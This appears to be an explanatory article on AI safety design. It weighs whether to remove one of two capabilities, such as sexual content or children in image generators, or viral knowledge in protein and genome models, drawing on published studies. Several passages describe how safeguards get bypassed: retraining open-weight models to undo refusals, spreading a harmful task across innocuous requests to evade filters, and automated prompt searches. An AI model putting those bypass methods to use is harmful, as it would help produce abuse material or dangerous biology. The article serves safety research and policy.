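# Which capability to remove when harm requires two together

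## How a harm can depend on two capabilities

Some kinds of misuse of generative AI require a model to have two abilities, each useful on its own. For example, the ability to draw children can be used to illustrate a school book, and the ability to draw sexual content has lawful adult uses, but a model with both abilities may be able to produce images of child sexual abuse. Similar cases exist in biology and computer security.

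A *component capability* is one of the two abilities that such a harmful use needs together. The *combination* is the use of both in one output or task. To prevent the harm, a developer may attempt *removal*, which means making the model unable to do something, as opposed to training it to refuse. Trying to keep both components by deleting only the training examples of the harmful combination is unreliable, because a model can combine things it has only seen separately.

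### Combining things seen apart

Most of the evidence comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a description. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled experiment in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture showed a single shape that was a circle or triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight kinds of picture. They trained a model on four of them, the large red circle and the three kinds that differed from it in one respect, and then asked it for the other four.

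The model learned to draw all eight kinds, starting with the training kinds and then those one step away from something in the training data. The small blue triangle, two steps away, came last and rather suddenly, at about the 40th pass through the data. Okawa and colleagues attribute the jump to the scores for shape, colour and size multiplying, since a picture counts as correct only if all three are right. A model that gets each of them right half the time succeeds on one picture in eight; at 90% each, it succeeds on about 73%. In their simplified model, if an ability has probability *p* of being learned at each training step, the chance that all *n* abilities are in place after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*. This chance stays low for a while and then climbs, and the climb comes later as *n* grows.

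The same arithmetic is the reason to think that removing one component could be enough. If the success rate on the combination is the product of the success rates on its two components, it cannot exceed the lower of them. For example, a model that cannot draw triangles at all will not draw blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues compared their method to research on mice and warned against applying the results directly to large commercial models. The pattern held only partly on photographs of celebrities. Later work has both strengthened and limited the finding. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can have the ability to combine even when it fails to do so on an ordinary request. Some models drew the missing combination on request after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did, but every model produced it from about step 6,000 when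 the researchers adjusted its internal signals directly. With the celebrity photographs, a model never learned to draw women wearing hats on request, but it produced such pictures under the same kind of adjustment.

The limits show up in pictures with several objects. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, point out that the earlier experiments used single objects with smoothly varying colours, which gives a model unusually dense coverage of the possible pairings. They trained models on scenes with several objects, and each time they held back more combinations, accuracy on the unseen ones fell. Accuracy held up best for new pairings of colour and object and worst for new spatial arrangements. When asked for two objects that had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one.

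Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, measured how much coverage is needed, meaning what share of the possible pairs a model must see in training. Four shapes and eight colours make 32 pairs, and models trained on three quarters of them drew every remaining pair correctly. Training on more pairs helped, but training on more images of the same pairs gave no consistent gain. Some pairings still failed. Even at the highest coverage, models that had to combine a shape with a number of objects got the shape right only 10% of the time.

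These results are discouraging for a developer who deletes only one harmful combination from the data. Both components still appear often and in many other pairings, and composition works best under those conditions.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment nearest to real harms. Friedrich and colleagues deleted every image that an automatic safety classifier flagged for violence, nudity, weapons or similar content, then trained image models on the rest. On 10,000 prompts, 90% of them designed to elicit unsafe images, 16.6% of the results were still unsafe. A stricter filter, which discarded an image if any of four classifiers flagged it, lowered this to 13.6%. With real photographs instead of synthetic images, the figure was 23.1%. The filters missed too few unsafe images to explain these rates, so Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the models compose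 unsafe images from individually safe ones. They infer this from what they ruled out, and the inference concerns broad categories of unsafe content. They could not legally train or test on unlawful images, and they say their figures are not evidence about such images.

### The developer's options

The developer can remove the first component, the second, both, or only the combination. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines the general task as choosing a set of concepts to remove from the training data so that the unwanted concept becomes very difficult to generate. Removing every example of either component also removes every example of the combination, since each of those contains both.

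As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model that cannot draw pencil sketches of cats. The training collection holds 1,000,000 images (all counts here are invented). Of these, 40,000 show cats, 25,000 are pencil sketches, and 500 are both.

| What the developer removes | Images discarded | Discarded images that are not cat sketches | What stays in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cat sketches | 500 | 0 | Cats in other styles, sketches of other things |
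| All pencil sketches | 25,000 | 24,500 | Cats in other styles |
| All cats | 40,000 | 39,500 | Sketches of other things |
| Both | 64,500 | 64,000 | Neither |

The first option discards very few images, but it leaves the model with thousands of cats and thousands of sketches to combine. Removing all sketches discards 49 other images for every cat sketch, and removing all cats discards 79, so sketches look like the better thing to give up. The count is a crude guide, though, because which loss matters more depends on whether the user is, say, an illustrator or a vet. Removing pictures of cats also removes the examples of sofas, gardens and hands in them. *Pristine Models* (2026) starts from the problem that a model trained only on the safe part of a collection misses useful visual information in the rest, and it proposes a way to keep that material while suppressing the unwanted concept.

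Removing both capabilities is unnecessary if either is completely removed, but it adds protection if the removal is incomplete. Creţu and colleagues describe a model that comes close to this, which Nichol and colleagues trained on data without people, excluding both children and sexual content. Its developers could not get it to draw people at all, even in harmless images. Creţu and colleagues consider such a model far less general than any available today.

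Researchers can also target the combination alone without deleting examples. In concept combination erasing, some try to stop a trained image model from joining two concepts that it can still draw separately.

### Removal, refusal and filters

*Data filtering* leaves chosen material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model more helpful for dangerous biology. Sorting a huge collection is expensive, and the sorting makes mistakes. Okawa and colleagues' model needed a minimum number of examples before it learned to vary a property, so a filter that lets a few through might still work. But for colour the minimum was about ten, and a filter that catches 95% of the invented cats above would miss 2,000. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that filtered text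 related to biological threats out of language models' training data, suggests that filtering can durably keep out scientific knowledge but does much less against behaviour, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests.

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the developer supplies examples of what the model should forget and tries to leave everything else unchanged. One family of methods runs ordinary training in reverse on those examples. Another pushes the model's internal signals towards random noise whenever the topic comes up. Unlearning something that an image model can depict is called *concept erasure*. Unlearning avoids a new training run, but it starts from a model that has already learned the material.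 *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) notes that many methods hide the knowledge without truly removing it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful, but doesn't remove its ability to fulfil them. People rate the model's answers, and further training favours the answers they rate well. This approach is flexible, since the same model can answer a student and refuse someone who evidently plans to do harm. But Wybitul argues that the model has only the user's words to go on, and users can lie. Developers can use removal and refusal training together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the training material, and separately trained the model on the principles it should follow.

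An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks what it should not show, without changing the model itself. Similar filters check the requests. When a harm needs two components, a filter can in principle block the combination and let each component pass on its own. But a user can spread a harmful task over several requests that each look ordinary, so that the combination never appears in one place. Filters also have trouble with new combinations. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026), a study of harmful images that arise from pairs of harmless concepts, found that training filters on such pairs improved detection of those pairs, but that the filters remained less reliable on others.

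How much these differences matter depends on who holds the model. Users reach a *closed-weight model* only through its developer's service, so the developer can run filters, watch for misuse and correct mistakes. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and retrain. Whoever downloads it can run it without the filters and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Preventing harm therefore depends much more on removal for open-weight models. The distinction is not absolute, because some developers of closed-weight models let customers retrain them through the service.

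### Three pairs of capabilities

The choice has come up in practice for image, biology and cyber models. In image generation, the two components are children and sexual content. They come from United States law, which defines child sexual abuse material as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that involves a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues, who tested removing the concept of children, split this definition into its two concepts. An image that lacks either concept falls outside the definition, so a model that truly could not depict one of them could not produce the unlawful image.

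The biological pair is less clearly defined. It consists of general biological modelling, such as predicting how genes and proteins behave, and knowledge of viruses. No law defines the harm as the sum of these two, and they overlap because viruses are made of genes and proteins, so a model with strong general skill already has part of what it needs to reason about them. Barez and colleagues describe the wider difficulty. Although a fact may be stored in one place in a model, a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, and harmless pieces can combine into a harmful capability.

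In cybersecurity, the components are finding flaws in software and then exploiting them, and both steps draw on much of the same understanding of how programs work. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could rebuild the ability to write exploits from basic programming concepts. They also warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. For the images, it follows logically that one removal is enough, provided the removal works, but for biology and cybersecurity that claim rests on an assumption about how knowledge is connected inside a model.

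A developer can judge any of these choices by three criteria. The first is *collateral loss*, the legitimate ability that is lost along with the target. The second is *relearning*, the return of a removed capability through further training, whether by a paying customer or by a stranger with a downloaded copy. The third is verification, or how the developer or anyone else can confirm that the capability is gone. Verification is difficult in all three fields because researchers often cannot test the real harm lawfully or safely. They instead test a *proxy*, a harmless stand-in that they hope behaves the same way.

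## Image models: remove sexual content or remove children

Stability AI faced this choice publicly in November 2022, when it released version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator. The company removed "NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning nude or sexual) images from the new version's training data. Emad Mostaque, the founder, told users that an open model could not have both children and NSFW content. He concluded that the options were to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW", as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

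Because the model was open, Stability AI could not rely on filters to block only the combination of sexual content and children. It had to remove one of the two capabilities and chose sexual content.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. LAION, the group behind the collection, also offers a classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives a strict cut-off of 0.1, so even an image with a score of 0.3, which means it was probably harmless, was excluded.

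Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported that the new dataset had made pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes much better, but that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in it. Users had to work harder to get decent pictures of people. Presumably a picture of a mountain scores close to zero and passes at any cut-off, while an ordinary photograph of a swimmer or a dancer often scores somewhere in the middle, where a strict cut-off would remove it.

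Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 in response to the complaints. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for that version, the company trained the 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps at the old cut-off, then for 155,000 steps at a cut-off of 0.98. At that setting the filter discards an image only when the classifier is almost certain. Stability AI said that the new filter still removed adult content, but this is true only if the classifier gives nearly all such content a score above 0.98. Faces and people were still listed among the things the model might not draw properly, although the filter is only one possible reason.

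The removal was also incomplete. Creţu and colleagues cite Gandikota and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024), who showed that the 2.x models could still generate sexually explicit images. "2.x" covers both versions, so the looser cut-off may partly explain this. Creţu and colleagues also criticise developers more generally for filtering by rule of thumb without first setting out what they wanted to make impossible, which makes it hard to work out afterwards why a filter failed.

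The best-known attempt to remove sexual content made the model worse at drawing people and still left some of the capability in place. It was a weak test of the idea because it used one classifier and two cut-offs near opposite ends of the scale. A developer with a better classifier might remove more of the capability and do less damage to the model's ability to draw people.

### The users' objections

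Many users saw the change as censorship, and Mostaque's explanation did not stop the accusations (Meyer 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). The most developed argument came from Unstable Diffusion, a community built around an NSFW model. One of its moderators compared image generators to an artist's brush, which nobody restricts, and argued that restrictions keep the generators from becoming useful tools. The group planned to crowdfund unrestricted models.

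The comparison is partly fair, because sexual images of adults have lawful uses and artists have painted nudes for centuries. But painting an image with a brush takes skill, whereas an image model can produce one for anyone who asks.

The Decoder reports two replies from Mostaque. He pointed out that users could restore sexual content through further training. This is a fair answer to an artist who wants to paint nudes, but it is awkward as a defence of the safety measure, because everybody else can do the same. He also said that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that includes both NSFW content and images of children. This second reply seems stronger to me against critics who accept that the combination is a real risk, because they have to argue for removing images of children instead.

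Some users were angry for a different reason. Version 2.0 no longer imitated the styles of particular artists, and many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted those artists' work, though Mostaque said it had not. The company had replaced the component that links words to pictures, and the old one, from OpenAI, had learned from far more celebrities and artists than the new one. Because both changes arrived in the same release, user complaints are a poor measure of what the NSFW filter alone removed.

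### What later Stability models did

Stability AI still chooses to remove sexual content. In a transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company says that it filters training data with NSFW classifiers, some its own and some open source, and that it does not collect data from adult websites. It now also uses unlearning after training. Staff and outside experts try to make each model produce harmful images before release, and if they succeed, the company trains the model further to remove the concepts involved.

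The company tests for the combination indirectly, by asking its models for adult nudity and sexual activity. It reports that it tested every model this way and found no problems related to child sexual abuse material. A British police unit that specialises in online child abuse also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release, and the model produced no such material. These are the company's own statements, and they don't include how many attempts the testers made. Still, the method points to a practical advantage of removing sexual content, since a developer can lawfully check whether the model can still produce it.

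The rules for users have become stricter too. In 2022, Mostaque said the aim was to protect children, not to censor NSFW images as such. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* now prohibits sexually explicit content in general.

### The Thorn recommendation and the company pledges

The other option, keeping children out, got its main institutional backing in April 2024, when Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, released guidance for AI developers. Thorn worked on it with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. The guidance, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), asks anyone who trains an open model to make best efforts to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It cites the experiments by Okawa and colleagues as background and gives the measure the higher of its two grades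 for expected impact.

The recommendation applies only to open models whose datasets contain adult sexual content. A developer who has already removed the sexual content can keep images of children, so Stability AI's 2022 decision is compatible with it. For de-ageing models, which make a person in a picture or film look younger, the guidance is to leave out sexual content instead.

Thorn (2024) announced that nine companies had committed to the principles behind the guidance: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles are vaguer than the recommendation, because they commit a company to "addressing the risk" from having children alongside adult sexual content in its training data but do not name a method. Meta (2024) added that it would apply them "as appropriate". Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual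 Abuse* contains a more specific promise to separate the two kinds of material in the training data for all its image, video and audio models, whether open or not.

A year later Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, collected the companies' accounts of what they had done. Several describe their data filtering:

| Company | What it reports filtering |
|---|---|
| Metaphysic | Separates sexual content from depictions of children, so that no model trains on both |
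| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity from image data |
| Anthropic | Has begun to apply a general NSFW filter to images from the web |
| Google | Removes child sexual abuse material and other exploitative or illegal content |
| Meta | Removes images and videos of child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI | Removes child sexual abuse material and other harmful content |

Of these companies, only Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, describes the separation that Thorn recommends. Mistral AI and Anthropic remove sexual content in general, though neither offered its own image generator at the time. The accounts from Google, Meta and OpenAI concern abuse material itself. The companies may well do more than they describe, and Thorn did not audit their accounts. No company in the table reports removing children from a general-purpose image model, and those that go beyond abuse material have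 mostly targeted sexual content.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, warns that even after abuse material is removed from training data, a model may still combine sexual content with depictions of children, and it calls on more companies to address this risk. Thorn also led the effort to set up a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standards, to turn the guidance into a recommended practice. In September 2025 the group voted to send its draft to ballot.

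### Which component is the better one to give up?

The best argument for removing children is that "child" is easier to define than sexual content. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter "child" because it is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". The law draws a line at 18, but people disagree about where sexual content begins, and a developer cannot build a good filter for a category without a clear definition. Their labelled data gives this some support. When people sorted 10,000 pictures by whether they showed a child, their final labels disagreed on only 63, and on 15 in a second set of 2,000.

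Fairness is another argument for removing children rather than sexual content. Thorn notes that what counts as pornographic depends heavily on context, and that a careless standard can add to discrimination against already marginalised groups. A developer who removes children does not have to decide which pictures of adults are acceptable. Adults also keep their lawful uses of the model, which is what critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 wanted.

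However, a concept that is easy to define can still be hard to detect. Many 17-year-olds look just like 19-year-olds in photographs. Metaphysic told Portnoff and Simpson that its tools for detecting sexual content were about 95% accurate, and that its tools for estimating age were generally less accurate. This is one company's experience, but it is evidence against the idea that children are easier to filter than sexual content.

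A developer who wants a general-purpose image generator has more reason to remove sexual content than to remove children. Children appear in pictures of families, schools, holidays and streets, so a generator without them would fail at many everyday requests. Sexual content is lawful, but most people who illustrate a report or design a poster don't need it. Removing it also helps prevent sexual images of adults made without their consent, which removing children would not do.

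A broad rule against nudity can also reduce staff exposure to sensitive material. Mistral AI gave this as its reason for removing all nudity first, without analysing what the images show. However, Thorn found that NSFW filters may overlook signals specific to abuse material, such as low production quality, so a developer who removes sexual content still needs separate tools to find abuse material.

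Removing sexual content looks like the better default for a general-purpose model, while removing children makes more sense for a specialised model whose users need adult nudity but not images of children. This judgement is about usefulness and does not settle which removal works better.

Nichol and colleagues avoided the choice by training GLIDE, an early OpenAI image generator, on data filtered to remove images of people. A filter for people does not need to judge anyone's age or decide what is explicit, but it discards far more data. In one of the collections that Creţu and colleagues used, about 42% of the images contain people and about 7% contain children, so even a perfect filter for people would discard about six times as many images as a perfect filter for children.

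### A test of removing children

Creţu and colleagues tested whether the narrower removal would be enough. They trained image models in pairs, one on a full collection of captioned images and one on the same collection automatically filtered to remove images of children. The training was otherwise identical, so any difference within a pair should come from the filtering. They did this for CC3M, which has about 2.3 million images of all kinds with carefully cleaned captions, and for LAION-Face, which has about 34 million images from the web, all with a human face in them.

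The models were small by commercial standards. As is common in the industry, the researchers trained only the image-generating part from scratch and reused existing components to read the request and compress images.

The researchers used a child wearing glasses as their proxy. Glasses stood in for sexual content and stayed in the training data. The researchers chose glasses because they can also change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes that person for a child.

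#### Finding the children

The first problem was finding the images to remove. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods that used the image, the caption or both. The best one detected 94% of the images of children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images of people that contained no children.

Filtering children out of CC3M meant discarding 27% of the collection, although only about 7% of it showed children. By these figures, roughly three out of four discarded images contained no child. The filter still missed about 9,800 images of children.

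LAION-Face was harder to filter. Labelling its images one at a time with the most accurate method for that collection would have taken an estimated 11,920 days, so the researchers used a faster method that caught 87% of the images of children and missed about 519,000. In a collection of two billion images with the same share of children as CC3M, even the 94% detector would miss more than eight million. Careful human labelling might do better, but few companies could afford it at that scale.

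#### What the filtered models could still do

Human raters then rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each generated image showed a child wearing glasses. With ordinary requests, filtering lowered their confidence by 2.4 points for the CC3M model and 2.1 points for the LAION-Face model.

This did not make the proxy image hard to get. With the filtered CC3M model, it took 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which implies a success rate of a little over one in five per attempt. With LAION-Face, it took 9. An automated search for requests that worked reduced these numbers to 9 for CC3M and 7 for LAION-Face.

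Creţu and colleagues take the lower numbers for LAION-Face as a sign that filtering will protect even less in commercial models, which learn from far more data. They may be right, but the two datasets differed in filtering as well as size. The LAION-Face filter missed a larger share of the children, who made up about 2% of the remaining images, compared with 0.6% for CC3M.

The filter also raised the apparent age of the children. Raters put their average age at between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models and about 15 for the filtered ones. With the automated search, the gap was slightly smaller, at around six and a half years. The higher apparent age could count as partial protection, since some American states punish offences involving younger children more severely. But a 15-year-old is still legally a child, so the images were still of the kind the researchers had set out to exclude.

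A filter that missed nothing would presumably do better. To imitate one, the researchers asked an existing model for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. They tried the name and 20 descriptions, five times each, and never got the character. This suggests that complete removal can stop people who only send requests, though an invented creature is an easier case than children, who share most of their features with adults. Further training undid the protection even when the filtering was perfect.

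#### How much this counts against removing children

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight models. This weakens the case for Thorn's recommendation, which is meant for open models in particular. Thorn expected the separation to make both direct misuse and retraining harder. The experiment provides modest support for the effect on direct misuse and evidence against the effect on retraining.

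The 12-attempt result is less damaging for closed-weight models than it may seem. The researchers tested data filtering on its own, but a company that runs its model as a service would normally combine filtering with checks on requests and images. Each extra attempt gives those checks another chance to catch the user. The researchers accept that such combinations need study, but they doubt that small barriers would deter people this motivated.

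The proxy is another source of uncertainty. Pictures of a child in glasses show a face and a clothed person, and a model's ability to make them may differ from its ability to make child sexual abuse material. The proxy could overestimate or underestimate that ability, and Creţu and colleagues say they cannot check this.

More importantly, they did not train a matching pair of models with sexual content removed and children kept, so their results cannot show that removing children is the weaker option. Detectors for sexual content miss images too, and Stable Diffusion 2.x kept some of the capability after filtering. The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues comes closer to the missing comparison, but they filtered out nudity together with other unsafe content. So far, the evidence on removing children comes from a controlled experiment, while the evidence on removing sexual content alone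 comes from the history of a commercial product.

### Side effects on other pictures

Removing children also changed how the models drew other things. A standard measure of overall image quality changed significantly in only two cases, so Creţu and colleagues tested three subjects that often appear with children. They asked each model 50 times for a "playground", a "mother" and a "woman", and had people rate the results.

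The LAION-Face model became worse at generating playgrounds, but the CC3M model did not. This is probably because every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground images mostly belong to children, so the filter also removed most of the playground images. More than half of the images in CC3M have no people in them, which left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

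The models had no more trouble drawing women than before, and in some cases mothers became easier to draw, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers contained fewer children and so were simpler to learn. However, raters judged the mothers to be older than before for both collections. The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures when asked for a mother or a woman, which suggests that it had become worse at producing realistic photographs of them. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

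To test whether the many false alarms caused the side effects, the researchers trained two more models with filters that raised fewer of them but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, this fixed two problems, as mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer came out more stylised. On CC3M, it created two new ones, as the images had fewer playgrounds and mothers came out more stylised. A more precise filter evidently helps in some places but does not eliminate the side effects.

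Creţu and colleagues expect larger image collections to solve part of the problem, because more pictures of playgrounds would remain after filtering. They don't expect size to correct how the models portray people. If young mothers are pictured holding a child more often than older mothers are, the filter will discard a larger share of the pictures of young mothers, and a model trained on the rest will draw mothers as older than they are, however large the collection.

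## Biology models: remove knowledge of viruses and keep general skill

Developers of biology models have had less reason to debate which capability to remove than developers of image models have, because a biology model without general skill in biology is useless. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known open-weight models, removed knowledge of viruses and kept the general skill.

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet. A protein language model learns by guessing missing letters in millions of protein strings, much as a chatbot learns from text, and a genome model does the same with DNA. To guess well, the model has to learn patterns that hold across living things, such as which changes to a protein usually break it.

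Keeping this skill would let one general model serve many kinds of research. Biohub's *ESM3*, the announcement of the model family that includes ESM3-open, argues that general models trained on diverse data are overtaking specialised ones, in biology as in other fields. The developers used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein that is only 58% similar to the closest known one. They have since moved from the company EvolutionaryScale to the non-profit Biohub. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports that Biohub's newest models have designed proteins that bind to five disease targets in cancer and immunology. Such work probably doesn't need much knowledge of viruses.

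Viruses are also easier to find in the data than children are in photographs. Public databases usually record which organism a protein came from, so a developer can look up most viral proteins instead of relying on a classifier that produces many false positives.

Removing knowledge of viruses while keeping general biology skill is difficult because the two overlap. If much of what a model learns from data on bacteria and animals carries over to viruses, deleting the viral data will achieve little.

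### What the developers left out

The non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released the biology model Evo 2 in February 2025. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. It can predict which mutations in a human gene linked to breast cancer are harmful, and it can write DNA sequences as long as a yeast chromosome.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Anyone can download Evo 2, and they did not want it to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause disease in people. They chose their safety measures with outside experts, who had pointed out the risks of open models after the first Evo was released.

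Tests by Brixi and colleagues suggest that the exclusion worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. When testers tried to make it write such proteins, the results were effectively random. But Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may get around the exclusion. They also had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison, so their tests don't show how well the model would have done without the exclusion.

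The exclusion leaves bacteriophages, a large class of viruses that infect bacteria, in the data. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, describes an experiment in which researchers used Evo 2 and other AI models to design new bacteriophages. Some of them worked when the researchers built them in the laboratory. The article, written by engineers in vaccine manufacturing and public health security, supports continuing this work because bacteriophages might one day treat bacterial infections. It also raises the question of whether safeguards are developing fast enough. Evo 2 evidently retains considerable knowledge of viruses, and its safety depends on that knowledge not carrying over to viruses that infect people.

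EvolutionaryScale excluded a broader range of data from ESM3-open, the 1.4-billion-parameter member of the ESM3 family. According to the model card, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses, including bacteriophages, and some proteins from organisms on a United States government list of dangerous agents and toxins, about 10.6 million sequences out of billions. They also deleted about 14% of the keywords users can choose to describe what a protein should do, because those keywords related to viruses or toxins. The developers called these steps a precaution. They asked outside scientists to review the model before its release, and the reviewers all agreed that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

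ESM3-open's developers also trained an unfiltered version with the same amount of computing. They used both models to rank mutations by how much damage they do to a protein, then compared the rankings with laboratory results. A score of 1 means that the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins from 0.28 to 0.17, which is about what a simple table of common amino acid substitutions achieves without any information about the protein. On other proteins, the score went from 0.46 to 0.45.

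The filter had much less effect on the model's ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins, where the score fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Presumably this is because all proteins fold by the same physics, so a model can learn most of what it needs from proteins that have nothing to do with viruses. A filter can therefore remove some kinds of knowledge about viruses while leaving others largely intact.

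### A test across model sizes

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect of filtering depends on the size of the model and the breadth of the filter, which Evo 2 and ESM3-open cannot show. Seven of the study's twelve authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

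The researchers trained 23 models from scratch, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used predecessor of ESM3. The models came in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from a full collection of about 49.5 million proteins and others from one of four filtered versions. The filters are nested, so each one removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the collection |
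|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

About four fifths of what the broadest filter removes is non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. The researchers removed them in case a model could learn about viruses from the resemblance. At the largest model size, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

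#### The three tasks

In the simplest task, the researchers hid one amino acid of a protein at a time and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct one. They averaged −log *p* over all the positions to get the cross-entropy, which is lower when the guesses are better. If it rises by 0.173, the typical probability of the correct amino acid has fallen by about 16%, because e^(−0.173) is about 0.84. They tested the models on 5,161 viral proteins and 3,000 others that they had kept out of the training data.

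Predicting the effects of mutations is closer to what biologists use these models for. Laboratories have altered certain proteins in many ways and measured how well each version works or how stable it is. Without using those measurements, the model scores each mutation as log *p*(new amino acid) − log *p*(original amino acid), so a change to which it assigns a low probability counts as harmful. As EvolutionaryScale had done, the researchers compared how the scores and the measurements ranked the mutations, using 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins.

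The last task, contact prediction, is to identify amino acids that are far apart along a protein's chain but touch when it folds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to use the model's internal signals to predict which pairs touch, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart. For a protein with *L* amino acids, they measured what share of the *L* most confident predictions was correct. They used 1,403 viral proteins and the same number of similar non-viral ones.

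#### What filtering removed

At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins had these effects compared with the unfiltered model:

| Task | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing hidden amino acids | Typical probability of the right answer about 16% lower | Less than 1% change |
| Predicting mutation effects | Correlation lower by 0.124 | Correlation changed by less than 0.009 |
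| Predicting contacts | 2.8 percentage points fewer correct | 0.6 percentage points more correct |

Removing viral proteins seems to have done very little harm to these models' abilities outside virology. By contrast, removing children from an image collection changed how models drew mothers and playgrounds.

The filter had much less effect on small models. At 8 million parameters, the typical probability the model assigned to the right viral amino acid fell by only about 0.6%, and mutation prediction did not get measurably worse until 650 million parameters. Small models contain little knowledge of viruses even without the filter. As models grow, unfiltered ones improve much faster on viral proteins than filtered ones, so the gap widens. Other researchers have also found a widening gap in general language models.

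From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models kept about 36% of the gain from scale on viral mutations and 99% on other proteins, where they gained 0.231 and the unfiltered models gained 0.232. The 36% is a share of the improvement, not of total ability, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%. Even so, the result is good evidence that filtering can limit a model's ability in one part of biology while the rest improves normally.

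This doesn't necessarily contradict Creţu and colleagues, who expected filtering to protect less in commercial image systems trained on far more data. Maiwald and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the training data the same size. They could also use labels to find the viruses, whereas the image filters missed thousands of pictures of children.

The filtered models' remaining skill with viral proteins probably comes from general biology. In the two largest sizes, filtering hurt predictions of how well a mutated viral protein functions more than predictions of whether it stays stable. Every protein needs to be stable, so this fits with the small loss in shape prediction for ESM3-open. Removing one component is less reassuring here than with images, because a model that has never seen a viral protein can still make some useful predictions about one.

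#### Where the loss was concentrated

The effect varied widely between groups of viruses, which the averages don't show. The researchers tested several groups separately, including viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens. In the 650-million-parameter model without viral proteins, about 82% of the loss in ability to guess amino acids came from viruses that infect humans but are not on those lists. The typical probability of the right answer fell by about 30% for these viruses and by about 7% for the listed pathogens.

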